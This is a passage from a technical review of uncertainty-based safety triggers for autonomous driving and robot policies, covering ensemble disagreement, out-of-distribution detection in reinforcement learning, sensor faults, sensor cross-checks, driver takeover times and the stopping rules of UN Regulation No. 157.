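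Long training can make the networks in an ensemble agree even when epistemic uncertainty remains. Suppose networks learn to predict on which side an oncoming car will pass, using recordings from many countries, half of which drive on the left. If nothing in the input reveals the country, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each side. Every well-trained network learns this, so the ensemble agrees, even though looking at the local traffic would settle the question. In Young's test of a simplified problem like this, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. A threshold on aleatoric uncertainty might still catch such a case, because each network predicts an even split.

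Tests on image classifiers suggest that these are practical problems. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that the networks in ensembles of five disagreed more, on average, on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for both groups, so it added little to what a single network's uncertainty already showed. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement detected unfamiliar images poorly when the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to that paper, demonstrations of the intuition that networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs tend to use toy data with few dimensions.

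The problem may get worse as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each member of an ensemble is itself an average of several models, the members differ less as more models are averaged. A large network may behave like such an average. Ensemble members can also agree for reasons other than size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that standard networks for graph data (items and the links between them) converged to very similar predictions despite different starting weights.

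### What randomized priors repair

Hoel and colleagues added fixed random networks to their driving agents, which solves some of these problems. The fixed networks are a deliberate source of disagreement, so disagreement no longer depends on which starting weights training left unchanged. They also process the raw input separately. If the trainable part of a network gives the cart and the car the same features, the fixed part can still give them different outputs, and the trainable part has learned to offset only the output for the car.

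Young accepts that an ensemble can represent uncertainty correctly if engineers draw its starting networks from a suitable prior and anchor training to that prior, as Osband and colleagues proposed. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that priors on a network's outputs gave better calibrated uncertainty than priors on its weights. That study used uncertainty to guide exploration and did not test a trigger.

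But engineers still have to choose the strength of the prior. In Young's linear model, starting weights with twice the correct spread make the variance four times too large. A threshold chosen on the same ensemble can compensate for a constant factor like this, but not for a prior too weak to make the networks disagree in unfamiliar states.

A prior also cannot respond to something missing from the input. The highway truck's state contains the positions and speeds of vehicles. A ladder lying in the lane doesn't change these values, so both the trainable and the fixed networks produce the same outputs as on an empty road.

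### Early tests on reinforcement learning agents

The first of two early studies, *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), tested whether detection improves as a situation becomes less familiar. It introduced UBOOD, a classifier that labels a situation unfamiliar if the epistemic uncertainty of its Q-value exceeds a threshold. The paper cites older work on regression models and neural networks that found epistemic uncertainty roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, so a region with a tenth of the data would have about ten times the uncertainty.

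They used two tasks that they could change step by step. In the first, an agent moved through a 12-by-4 grid from a start in the left room to a goal in the right room. Each of seven changes shifted the range of starting positions one square to the right and the range of goals one square to the left, until the two had roughly swapped sides. In the second, LunarLander, an agent had to land a spacecraft on a pad. It trained with the pad in the upper left, and five changes moved the pad towards the lower right.

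The researchers compared an ensemble of ten output layers with shared early layers, the same ensemble with a randomized prior, and a version of dropout that learns its own dropout rates. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar situations that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.67 if half of the situations are unfamiliar.

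In LunarLander, the ensemble with priors did best, reaching an F1 score of 0.903 at the largest change. The ensembles generally detected larger changes better, while dropout's results varied widely and showed no such pattern. An ensemble may therefore be least reliable just outside its training conditions. The threshold was also low, at one standard deviation above the average score in familiar conditions. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of decisions in those conditions would raise a false alarm.

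In the second early study, from 2022, Charpentier and colleagues set four requirements for uncertainty estimates and compared four methods. Two of the requirements concern an agent that chooses actions using one randomly drawn estimate of each action's value. The agent should learn faster and cope better with new conditions when the draw reflects epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel | Evidential network |
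|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls with more training in the same environment | no | no | no | yes |
| Epistemic draws speed up learning more than aleatoric draws | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | no | no | yes | yes |
| Epistemic draws help more than aleatoric draws in new conditions | yes | yes | no | yes |

Deep kernel learning compares a state's features with a set of learned reference points. If the features are far from all of these points, the uncertainty rises to its maximum. The method doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so it can't meet the requirements that involve comparing them.

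An evidential network estimates how much evidence $n$ the training data provide for a state. It then blends its own prediction $\chi$ with a deliberately vague prior $\chi_{\text{prior}}$:

$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}$$

With $n_{\text{prior}} = 1$, the network's prediction gets 99 per cent of the weight when the evidence is 99 and about 1 per cent when it is 0.01, with the rest going to the vague prior.

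Charpentier and colleagues tested the four methods on LunarLander and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. They replaced every observation with random noise to create an extremely unfamiliar environment. Deep kernels and evidential networks detected the noise very well, while dropout and an ensemble of 80 networks did poorly. They also disturbed the observations, the actions and the physics by increasing amounts. Deep kernels and evidential networks consistently became less certain when the observations were disturbed, but disturbed actions were the hardest change for all four methods.

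For deep kernels and evidential networks, there is also a proof that uncertainty becomes high as an input grows without limit. An oncoming car a hundred metres away is unfamiliar to the highway agent, but its position and speed are ordinary finite numbers, so the proof doesn't cover it. The early layers could still map it onto familiar features.

Both studies used LunarLander but reached different conclusions about ensembles. Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the landing pad and got their best LunarLander results with a prior, while Charpentier and colleagues fed noise to independently trained networks without priors. Both studies used small networks and toy tasks, so they are better evidence that the choice of method and test matters than that any one method will work on a road.

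### Familiar states with unfamiliar physics

A situation can also be unfamiliar because an action has a different effect than it did in training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from reaching a state that was rare in training. Suppose the highway truck is travelling at 25 metres per second on ice, and brakes hard enough that it would normally slow by 4 metres per second each second. If the ice reduces this to 1, the truck is travelling at 24 metres per second after one second instead of 21. Both speeds are familiar from training, so the speed alone gives no cause for the Q-networks to disagree.

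Prashant and colleagues built a detector that checks the transition from one state to the next. Five networks learn to reconstruct the next state when given the current one. If all five make unusually large errors, the detector treats the transition as unfamiliar. The researchers compared it with several earlier methods, including the dropout version of UBOOD, on four simulated tasks. Each task had 1,000 unchanged runs, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physical settings. The table gives the AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

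| Task | Dropout, rare states | Dropout, altered settings | Transition detector, rare states | Transition detector, altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The dropout score recognised rare states about as well as the transition detector in three of the four tasks. It did much worse with altered settings, and on the four-legged robot the score tended to be lower in the altered runs than in the normal ones. An ensemble might have done better, since dropout was also the weakest version of UBOOD in the original tests. But an ensemble of Q-networks would still receive only the current state, which may not look unusual when the physics changes.

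These results don't show how large a change must be for a detector to flag it. For the pendulum, the researchers set gravity to 10 in training and drew test values at random from 0.1 to 50. They pooled the results, so a tiny change counted the same as a fivefold one.

A transition detector can react only after the agent has acted, but disagreement between Q-networks can give an earlier warning because uncertainty about later states spreads back to earlier ones. The truck would need both detectors to cover an unfamiliar obstacle ahead and an unfamiliar road surface.

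### Novelty and failure

A trigger has to predict failure, which is different from recognising an unfamiliar input. Four combinations are possible:

| | The agent succeeds | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | The truck follows ordinary traffic on its training highway | A robot arm's networks agree on how to place a ring over a peg, and it misses |
| Unfamiliar situation | Two robot arms close a box of a new size | The truck would hit a stopped car |

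A novelty score correctly stays low in ordinary traffic and rises for the stopped car. But it raises a false alarm when the robot arms can close the new box, as all three novelty detectors did in Agia and colleagues' test. It also misses the failure with the familiar ring and peg.

Better novelty detection can't remove these errors. Suppose 18 of 900 familiar runs fail, and 40 of 100 unfamiliar runs fail. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm on all 100 unfamiliar runs and no others. It would miss 18 of the 58 failures (31 per cent) and interrupt 60 of the 942 good runs (6.4 per cent).

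If engineers improve the policy so that only 10 of the unfamiliar runs fail, the same detector misses 18 of 28 failures, or 64 per cent, and its false-alarm rate rises to 9.3 per cent. Knowing that a situation is new becomes less useful as the agent gets better at handling new situations.

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023), Eilers, Burton and colleagues argue that a detector must recognise risk-increasing novelty early enough for the system to reach a safe state. They trained an ensemble to move through a 10-by-10 grid with familiar obstacles, then added an obstacle of a kind it had never encountered.

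Their uncertainty score is the variance in the number of votes the networks give each of the four directions. If eight networks all vote to go up, the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 12. If each direction gets two votes, the variance is 0, so a low variance means high uncertainty. But when the goal lies diagonally ahead, going up and going right are equally good. The votes may then split 4, 4, 0 and 0, which lowers the variance to 4 even though the situation is familiar and safe.

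To correct for this, the researchers replaced the unknown obstacle with a familiar one, calculated the score again and used the difference between the two scores. Disagreement that would have occurred anyway then cancels out. They tested every position of the agent and the obstacle, and assumed that the agent would avoid the obstacle after an alarm:

| Method | Average probability of a miss | Average probability of a false alarm |
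|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 4.2% | – |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Difference from the familiar scene | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Plain disagreement prevented most of the collisions, and the correction removed about a third of the remaining misses at a similar false-alarm rate. However, the correction requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and what to replace it with. The researchers knew this because they had placed the obstacle themselves. A car on a real road would first have to find the unfamiliar object, which is a large part of the trigger's purpose.

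### Why the false-alarm rate changes with the conditions

With a fixed threshold, the rate of false alarms depends on the conditions. Suppose that in dry weather the highest uncertainty score in each successful run is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.147 then gives false alarms in 1 per cent of successful runs. If rain makes the images noisier and raises the mean to 0.12, the same threshold gives false alarms in about 9 per cent of successful runs, even if the car drives just as well. If fog hides distant vehicles and lowers the mean to 0.08, false alarms almost disappear, but the trigger will miss more failures if the scores of failing runs have fallen too.

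A new city could have the same effect, because cars normally pass closer together in narrower streets, which may raise the scores in traffic that the agent handles well. In surgery, stiffer tissue moves differently when a robot pulls it, which could change how much the networks disagree after the first movement. Thompson and colleagues' thresholds carried over from chicken to beef, but they may not carry over to living tissue. None of the driving studies measured false alarms in new weather or in a new city. The nearest evidence comes from FIPER, the robot-arm monitor, whose false-alarm rates were more than twice their targets when the tests included new objects and positions.

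To recalibrate, engineers need successful runs from the new conditions. A conformal threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate requires at least 99 successful runs. To get that rate in each of four kinds of weather, by day and by night, in each of five cities, engineers need 99 runs for each of 40 combinations, or 3,960 runs. The trigger must not stop the car during these runs, so a person has to supervise the car in conditions it may not handle. The car also has to recognise which conditions it is in so that it uses the right threshold.

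Pooling the conditions takes fewer runs but controls only the average false-alarm rate. Suppose 90 per cent of the runs are dry and 10 per cent are wet. A threshold that gives false alarms in 1 per cent of good runs overall then gives them in about 0.5 per cent of the dry ones and 5.6 per cent of the wet ones, and a passenger in a rainy city would experience the higher rate.

Recalibration doesn't improve the agent's driving, either. If the car drives worse in the rain, raising the threshold for rainy conditions reduces false alarms but also suppresses some correct ones. Engineers could instead train the agent on rainy drives, but this changes its scores, so they would have to recalibrate using drives left out of training.

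Young separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. Another 10,000 drives on a one-way highway would give the truck no data on oncoming traffic, yet the trigger could pass every calibration check on those drives. Engineers have to test the trigger with an oncoming car to find out how it responds.

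## What happens to the trigger when a sensor fails?

A sensor fault can raise the uncertainty score, leave it low or keep the alarm on permanently. The result depends mostly on whether the faulty reading resembles the training data. Heavy noise and black images usually don't, so the score should rise. A delayed reading, a small constant error or a road with a car missing can look normal, and the trigger may then fail to fire while the agent makes a dangerous choice.

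The experiments below used agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulators, and driving and robot policies trained by imitation. None of them measured how much a driving agent's Q-networks disagree when a sensor fails, so for agents like Hoel and colleagues' highway truck, we can only infer the effect from how the disagreement score works.

### A missing car on an ordinary road

The trigger computes its score from the same sensor data that the agent uses to choose an action. A single sensor fault can therefore cause a bad action and also keep the trigger from detecting it.

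Suppose the highway truck gets the positions of other vehicles from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the lidar misses a car stopped 200 metres ahead, the ten networks receive a state with no vehicle in the lane. Their training included many clear lanes, so their outputs all favour driving on, and the score stays near its usual 0.01, half the threshold. Randomized priors can't help here, just as they couldn't with the ladder in the lane.

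A better uncertainty estimate wouldn't help either. If $u(o)$ is the score for an observation $o$, and the faulty lidar produces the same observation as a healthy lidar on a clear road, then

$$u(o_{\text{stopped car, faulty lidar}}) = u(o_{\text{clear road, healthy lidar}})$$

Any threshold low enough to catch the missing car would also stop the truck on that clear road. An attacker who alters the inputs can also keep the uncertainty score low while the agent makes a mistake.

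The trigger can still help if the fault is short. The truck needs up to 103 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so it has about 3.9 seconds to react after the car comes within range. If the lidar recovers after 5 seconds, only 75 metres remain. Even if the alarm sounds at once, the truck will still hit the car at between 5 and 15 metres per second.

### Noise, offsets and delays

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a reinforcement learning agent that lands the simulated LunarLander spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal landings. For each sensor fault, they recorded 20 more runs and altered the readings from step 166 onwards. The AUC measures how well a detector distinguishes the altered readings from the original ones at the same moments.

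| Fault | Change to the readings | AUC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors in every reading | 0.999 |
| Lost readings | Random readings set to zero | 0.998 |
| Mixed-up readings | Values shuffled over time | 0.999 |
| Shift | Values moved by up to two standard deviations and made more variable | 0.997 |
| Delay | Values from up to ten steps earlier | 0.697 |

Noise is easy to detect because it makes the spacecraft appear to jump in physically impossible ways. A delayed reading is much harder to detect because it was correct a moment ago, so its values look normal both individually and in combination. The best detector for delays predicted the next state from the current state and action, then measured the prediction error.

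These figures are for the best of eight detectors, and a team wouldn't know in advance which one that would be. One of the eight measured disagreement in an ensemble that predicted the next state. Its AUC averaged 0.720 across all nine faults in the study, which included engine faults and altered physics. An ensemble of Q-networks might do better or worse.

Mittag and colleagues also altered these readings after the landings, so the agent never acted on the altered values. In a real failure, wrong actions could eventually take the spacecraft into unfamiliar states and raise the score, though perhaps too late.

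Even noise can be hard to detect if its errors are correlated over time and so change slowly. If a car stays 50 metres away, independent errors might give readings of 50, 46 and 53, which look wrong, while correlated errors might give 50, 51 and 52, which look like the car pulling away. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the leading detectors of the time failed on this kind of disturbance.

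A constant offset can be just as hard to notice. If a lidar adds 10 metres to every distance, a 40-metre gap reads as 50. Both are familiar distances, so the score will probably stay low. A truck approaching a stationary car at 25 metres per second would then react 0.4 seconds late. The score will probably rise only if the offset is large enough to put objects in unfamiliar positions, such as vehicles beside the road.

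For a robot arm, an offset may not appear in the camera image. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a set of tests for VLAs, separates faults that change the image from faults that don't. The second group includes a calibration error between camera and arm, which rotates every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees. A 10-degree error makes a 30-centimetre movement end about 5 centimetres from its target. The image looks normal before the movement, so a trigger that uses only the camera image can't respond until the arm has gone to the wrong place.

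Delays are dangerous for the same reason as offsets. A half-second delay makes the gap to the stationary car look 12.5 metres longer than it is. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning agents in simulated driving and found that performance fell almost steadily as the delay grew.

### Black and frozen cameras

A camera that stops working may deliver a black image or keep repeating its last good one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested both faults on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T. The robot had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The table gives results for π0.5 in simulation, with the fault present from the start of each run. The policy also received the arm's position readings.

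| Camera fault | Task success | Runs that moved another object | Runs with sustained high force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

Frozen images did more harm than black ones on all three measures, although black wrist images caused more dropped objects if the fault began after the gripper had closed. The movements also gave little early sign of a freeze. When the wrist camera froze, both policies moved in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, their directions were almost unrelated to the normal ones.

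Suh and colleagues didn't record an uncertainty score, but its behaviour is easy to predict if the frozen image is the only input. Each network in an ensemble receives the same image at every step and returns the same output, so the score freezes too. The trigger then stays on or off, depending on whether the score was above or below the threshold when the image froze. If the networks also receive position readings, these change as the arm moves while the image stays the same, and this unfamiliar combination might raise the score.

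A black image should raise the uncertainty score unless the model was trained on similar images. Suh and colleagues found that training a policy on black images improved task success in some conditions but could increase unintended contact. Such training could also make an ensemble's members agree on black images, so their disagreement would no longer set off the trigger. Randomized priors can fail on black images too. If the software represents black as zeros and the fixed networks have no bias terms (constants added inside the network), they all output zero and add no disagreement.

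If a fault raises the uncertainty score and persists, the score may stay high, as it did for much of the task when Empleo and colleagues moved the camera in their suturing tests. The alarm then correctly indicates a problem with the image but doesn't separate safe moments from dangerous ones.

A broken camera doesn't always make the robot fail, either. When π0.5 controlled a real robot putting a block in a bowl, it succeeded in all 10 trials with working cameras, 9 of 10 when the scene camera's image was black, and 5 of 10 when that image was frozen. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. A trigger that stopped the robot whenever the scene camera went black would have raised nine false alarms and one correct one. But in two of the nine successful trials, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, so some of those stops might have been worthwhile.

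### Training the score on faults

Engineers can also damage the sensor data on purpose during training and teach a network to report the damage. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, did this for a driving policy trained by imitation in CARLA. The policy used a front camera and a lidar. For each part of the camera image and lidar scan, a network predicted an unreliability score $V$. Since the training program had caused the damage itself, it knew the severity $M$ at every point, from 0 for none to 1 for complete destruction. It taught the network to aim for

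$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\, e^{\alpha M}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the score's target is about 4.5 times its normal value where the data is half destroyed and 20 times where it is completely destroyed. An ensemble's disagreement has no such target and rises only if the networks' outputs happen to differ.

Tao and colleagues tested the score on new routes, using the most severe third of cases for each fault. Severity here is the average damage over the whole image or scan.

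| Sensor | Fault | Severity | Score relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Signal loss (black, white or snow) | 100% | 37.5× |
| Camera | Motion blur | 91% | 29.1× |
| Camera | Patches of glare | 70% | 22.8× |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens | 59% | 11.8× |
| Camera | Darkness | 60% | 7.1× |
| Camera | Patches of noise | 45% | 5.8× |
| Camera | Ghost images | 31% | 3.6× |
| Camera | Colour shift | 11% | 1.1× |
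| Lidar | Signal loss (false returns) | 100% | 57.9× |
| Lidar | Blocked sector | 64% | 37.7× |
| Lidar | Lost returns, depending on distance | 52% | 6.2× |
| Lidar | Noise | 54% | 5.7× |
| Lidar | Dust | 18% | 3.2× |

The score at least tripled for twelve of the thirteen faults. It hardly changed with the colour shift, even though training had included that fault. Tao and colleagues suspect that the network is insensitive to colour changes, and they didn't test whether the shift made the driving worse.

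These are average increases, not detection rates, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. If the score in good conditions sometimes reaches four times its average, a threshold above that level would miss a typical dust fault. The network had also trained on all thirteen kinds of fault, so the results don't show how it would react to a new kind.

All five lidar faults also leave traces in the scan. For example, the simulated blocked sector contains scattered false returns close to the sensor, so it doesn't look like a clear road. None of the faults removes a single car and leaves everything else intact. Adding such a fault to training wouldn't solve the problem, because a scan with the car removed would be identical to a scan of the same road without the car, and the network would have to classify one as damaged and the other as healthy.

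The score mainly served to give damaged data less weight, so that the car could keep driving on the rest. With both sensors faulty, the car achieved a driving score, which combines distance covered with traffic violations, of 38.2 out of 100, compared with 24.5 for an established system. It covered 86.8 per cent of the route on average, so most of the lost points came from violations. When a sensor's signal is lost completely, none of its data is reliable, and Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback.

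Engineers can also give such a score to a reinforcement learning agent. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) found that an agent adapted better to changing conditions when its input included the uncertainty of its camera perception. The agent can learn to drive more cautiously when visibility is poor, but it still depends on the perception system's estimate of its own uncertainty.

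### Comparing sensors

Independent checks test for sensor faults directly, regardless of which action the agent would choose. If a truck's camera shows a stopped car but its lidar shows a clear lane, at least one sensor is wrong, and the software can slow the truck before identifying which one.

The benefit of comparing sensors depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each of two sensors misses a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car once in a million encounters. But if fog hides the car from both once in 10,000 encounters, joint misses become about a hundred times as common. Comparison can't detect joint misses because the sensors agree. It can also cause false alarms, for instance when a camera detects a car that is still beyond the lidar's range.

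Zollicoffer and colleagues used a related method to choose between sensors. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The agent measures surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its estimate of the situation with the new reading and its prediction without that reading. Surprise rose as the researchers added more noise. When it was unusually high, the agent switched to the combination of sensors that gave the lowest surprise. In CARLA, the agent kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed, while an unprotected agent's rewards often fell to zero or below.

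At least one sensor always worked in these tests. Four of the seven available inputs were versions of an overhead map drawn by the simulator, which a real car would have to build from its other sensors. The method could also choose the wrong sensor in the stopped car example. The model predicts a clear road before the car comes into view. If the camera then shows the car and the lidar doesn't, the correct camera image is more surprising than the lidar reading, and the agent might discard it.

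### Physical plausibility and timing

Software can also check whether readings obey physics. A car 60 metres ahead can't vanish in a tenth of a second, so a program that tracks vehicles can keep it on the map and slow the truck. But if the lidar never detected the car, the program has no track to continue. A constant offset in the readings can also pass this check. As the truck approaches a stationary car, the measured gap might be 50, 47.5 and 45 metres instead of 40, 37.5 and 35. It still shrinks at the right rate, because the offset cancels out when the program subtracts one reading from the next.

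Sensor delays are easiest to detect when the measured value is changing. If a truck brakes and its measured speed doesn't fall for half a second, the speed reading is probably late. At a steady speed, the old and new readings are the same, so this check can't detect a delay.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a more direct method, a timing check, for an autonomous racing car. Each sensor signal has a flag that is 1 if valid and up to date, and 0 if missing or timed out. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its motion sensor, its wheel-speed signal or both of its position sources (satellite and lidar). If it loses only a separate velocity sensor, it switches to a degraded mode. These rules don't require an estimate of the policy's uncertainty, and an engineer can test them by unplugging a cable.

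Timing checks don't test what a message contains. A lidar scan that misses a car can still arrive on time, and so can a frozen image if the camera's software keeps sending it with a new timestamp. Comparing successive images can catch the freeze, since even a stationary camera normally produces slightly different images because of sensor noise. Detecting delays also requires accurate timestamps. If the computer records when an image arrived instead of when the camera took it, an old image will seem new.

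### Self-tests and the Tesla investigation

In a self-test, a sensor or its software checks for known faults, such as a stopped lidar motor or a blocked lens. The test can miss any problem it wasn't designed to find. For example, a working lidar may still get no usable reflection from a particular car.

Tesla's cars have a system meant to detect when their cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it works. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention and take over when necessary. NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that might be connected to poor visibility, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more.

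The agency said that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's statement that in each of these crashes the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning system and found, in its own analysis, that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

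The investigation is still open, and the warning system measures visibility, not the driving policy's uncertainty. But the reported crashes resemble the missing-car case because the software had no record of the vehicle ahead when it needed to react.

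## Is it safe to stop or hand over once the alarm sounds?

Stopping is safe if the machine can stop in a safe place before it reaches the danger. Handing over is safe if a person can take control before something goes wrong. Traffic and surgery often don't meet these conditions. Robotaxis have also blocked streets while waiting for help, even though waiting may be sensible for any one car.

No company has shown that uncertainty in a value function or a policy caused the stops and requests for help described below. These cases are therefore evidence about how safe it is to stop or ask for help, not about how good the uncertainty estimates are. The studies of human drivers measure how people react, which doesn't depend on whether the car learned by reinforcement learning or imitation.

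### Braking, pulling over and asking for advice

Braking in the lane is the simplest response because the vehicle doesn't need to find a gap in another lane. The main danger is being hit from behind. Suppose a truck travels at 25 metres per second, and a car follows 25 metres behind at the same speed. The car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared, like Hoel and colleagues' highway truck, the gap never falls below 16 metres. If it brakes at 10, the limit in one of their intersection studies, the car hits it at a relative speed of about 17 metres per second. But when braking at 4, the truck needs 78 metres to stop instead of 31.

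Pulling over gets a vehicle out of traffic, but the vehicle may have to cross other lanes using the same sensors and software that raised the alarm. It also has to determine whether moving is safe. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. A rule against moving after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars stopped in fast traffic after minor bumps.

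A vehicle can also ask a remote operator for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its robotaxis send specific questions to remote operators and can use or reject the answers. The connection delay is typically 150 milliseconds each way for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 7.5 to 12.5 metres during the round trip. The operator's thinking time matters more, since at that speed the car would travel 1.5 kilometres in a minute. Remote advice therefore suits a car that has already stopped or can drive safely while it waits.

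### How quickly drivers take over

If the car has a driver, the system can return control to them. Takeover time is the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. In one collection of 520 results, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds.

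*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) excludes the longest time in that range as an outlier because no other result exceeded 8.7 seconds. But each result is the average for a group of drivers under one test condition, so some drivers took longer. Liang and colleagues also note that takeover times usually have a long upper tail. A system that allows only the average time will therefore give a substantial share of drivers too little time.

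Drivers also need time after they first touch the controls to understand the situation and steer or brake well enough to avoid the danger. Liang and colleagues compared the notice that various studies recommend with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over and needed another 6 seconds before the car reached the danger. The recommended notice ranged from 5 to 15 seconds in total. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds, but one study found that drivers understood the situation poorly with that much notice.

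The best amount of notice depends on what researchers measure. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Real cars can give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Few drivers could respond in time to such a request, even if it was correct.

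Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This could be a particular problem for an uncertainty trigger, because it has to fire before the recoverability horizon, while a response can still succeed, and the driver may not yet see anything wrong. The uncertainty score may also have risen because of something that looks ordinary to a person, such as an unusual trailer.

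Some drivers don't respond at all. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, there were four takeover requests, and two or three participants failed to react to each one. The automation had to intervene in most of the takeovers, but most participants believed they had handled them alone, so asking drivers how a handover went is a poor way to test it.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

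*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a lane for long periods. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

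When the system can't continue, it has to ask the driver to take over and follow this timetable:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Keeps driving, and shuts off films and other distractions on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the request more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself if the driver hasn't taken over |

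The regulation calls the automatic stop a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If it can change lanes, it should stop wherever the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. It can't drive off again until a person operates the controls.

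At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds before it may start this manoeuvre and needs another 163 metres to stop, or 524 metres in total. The regulation also lets the car slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared until it reaches 80 kilometres per hour, the total falls to about 332 metres.

The system still has to avoid collisions during those 10 seconds. It may stop early if something blocks the road, and it must brake harder or swerve if a crash is imminent. At 25 metres per second, Hoel and colleagues' truck would reach a stopped car 200 metres ahead in 8 seconds, so it would have to act before the 10 seconds were up.

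This is awkward for an uncertainty trigger, because the controller has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the trigger has flagged it as unreliable. The regulation allows an immediate minimum risk manoeuvre only after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. An unfamiliar scene seems closer to what the regulation calls an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. In these cases the system must first prompt the driver to take over. A manufacturer that used an uncertainty trigger would therefore need a simpler controller that could drive safely during the waiting period.

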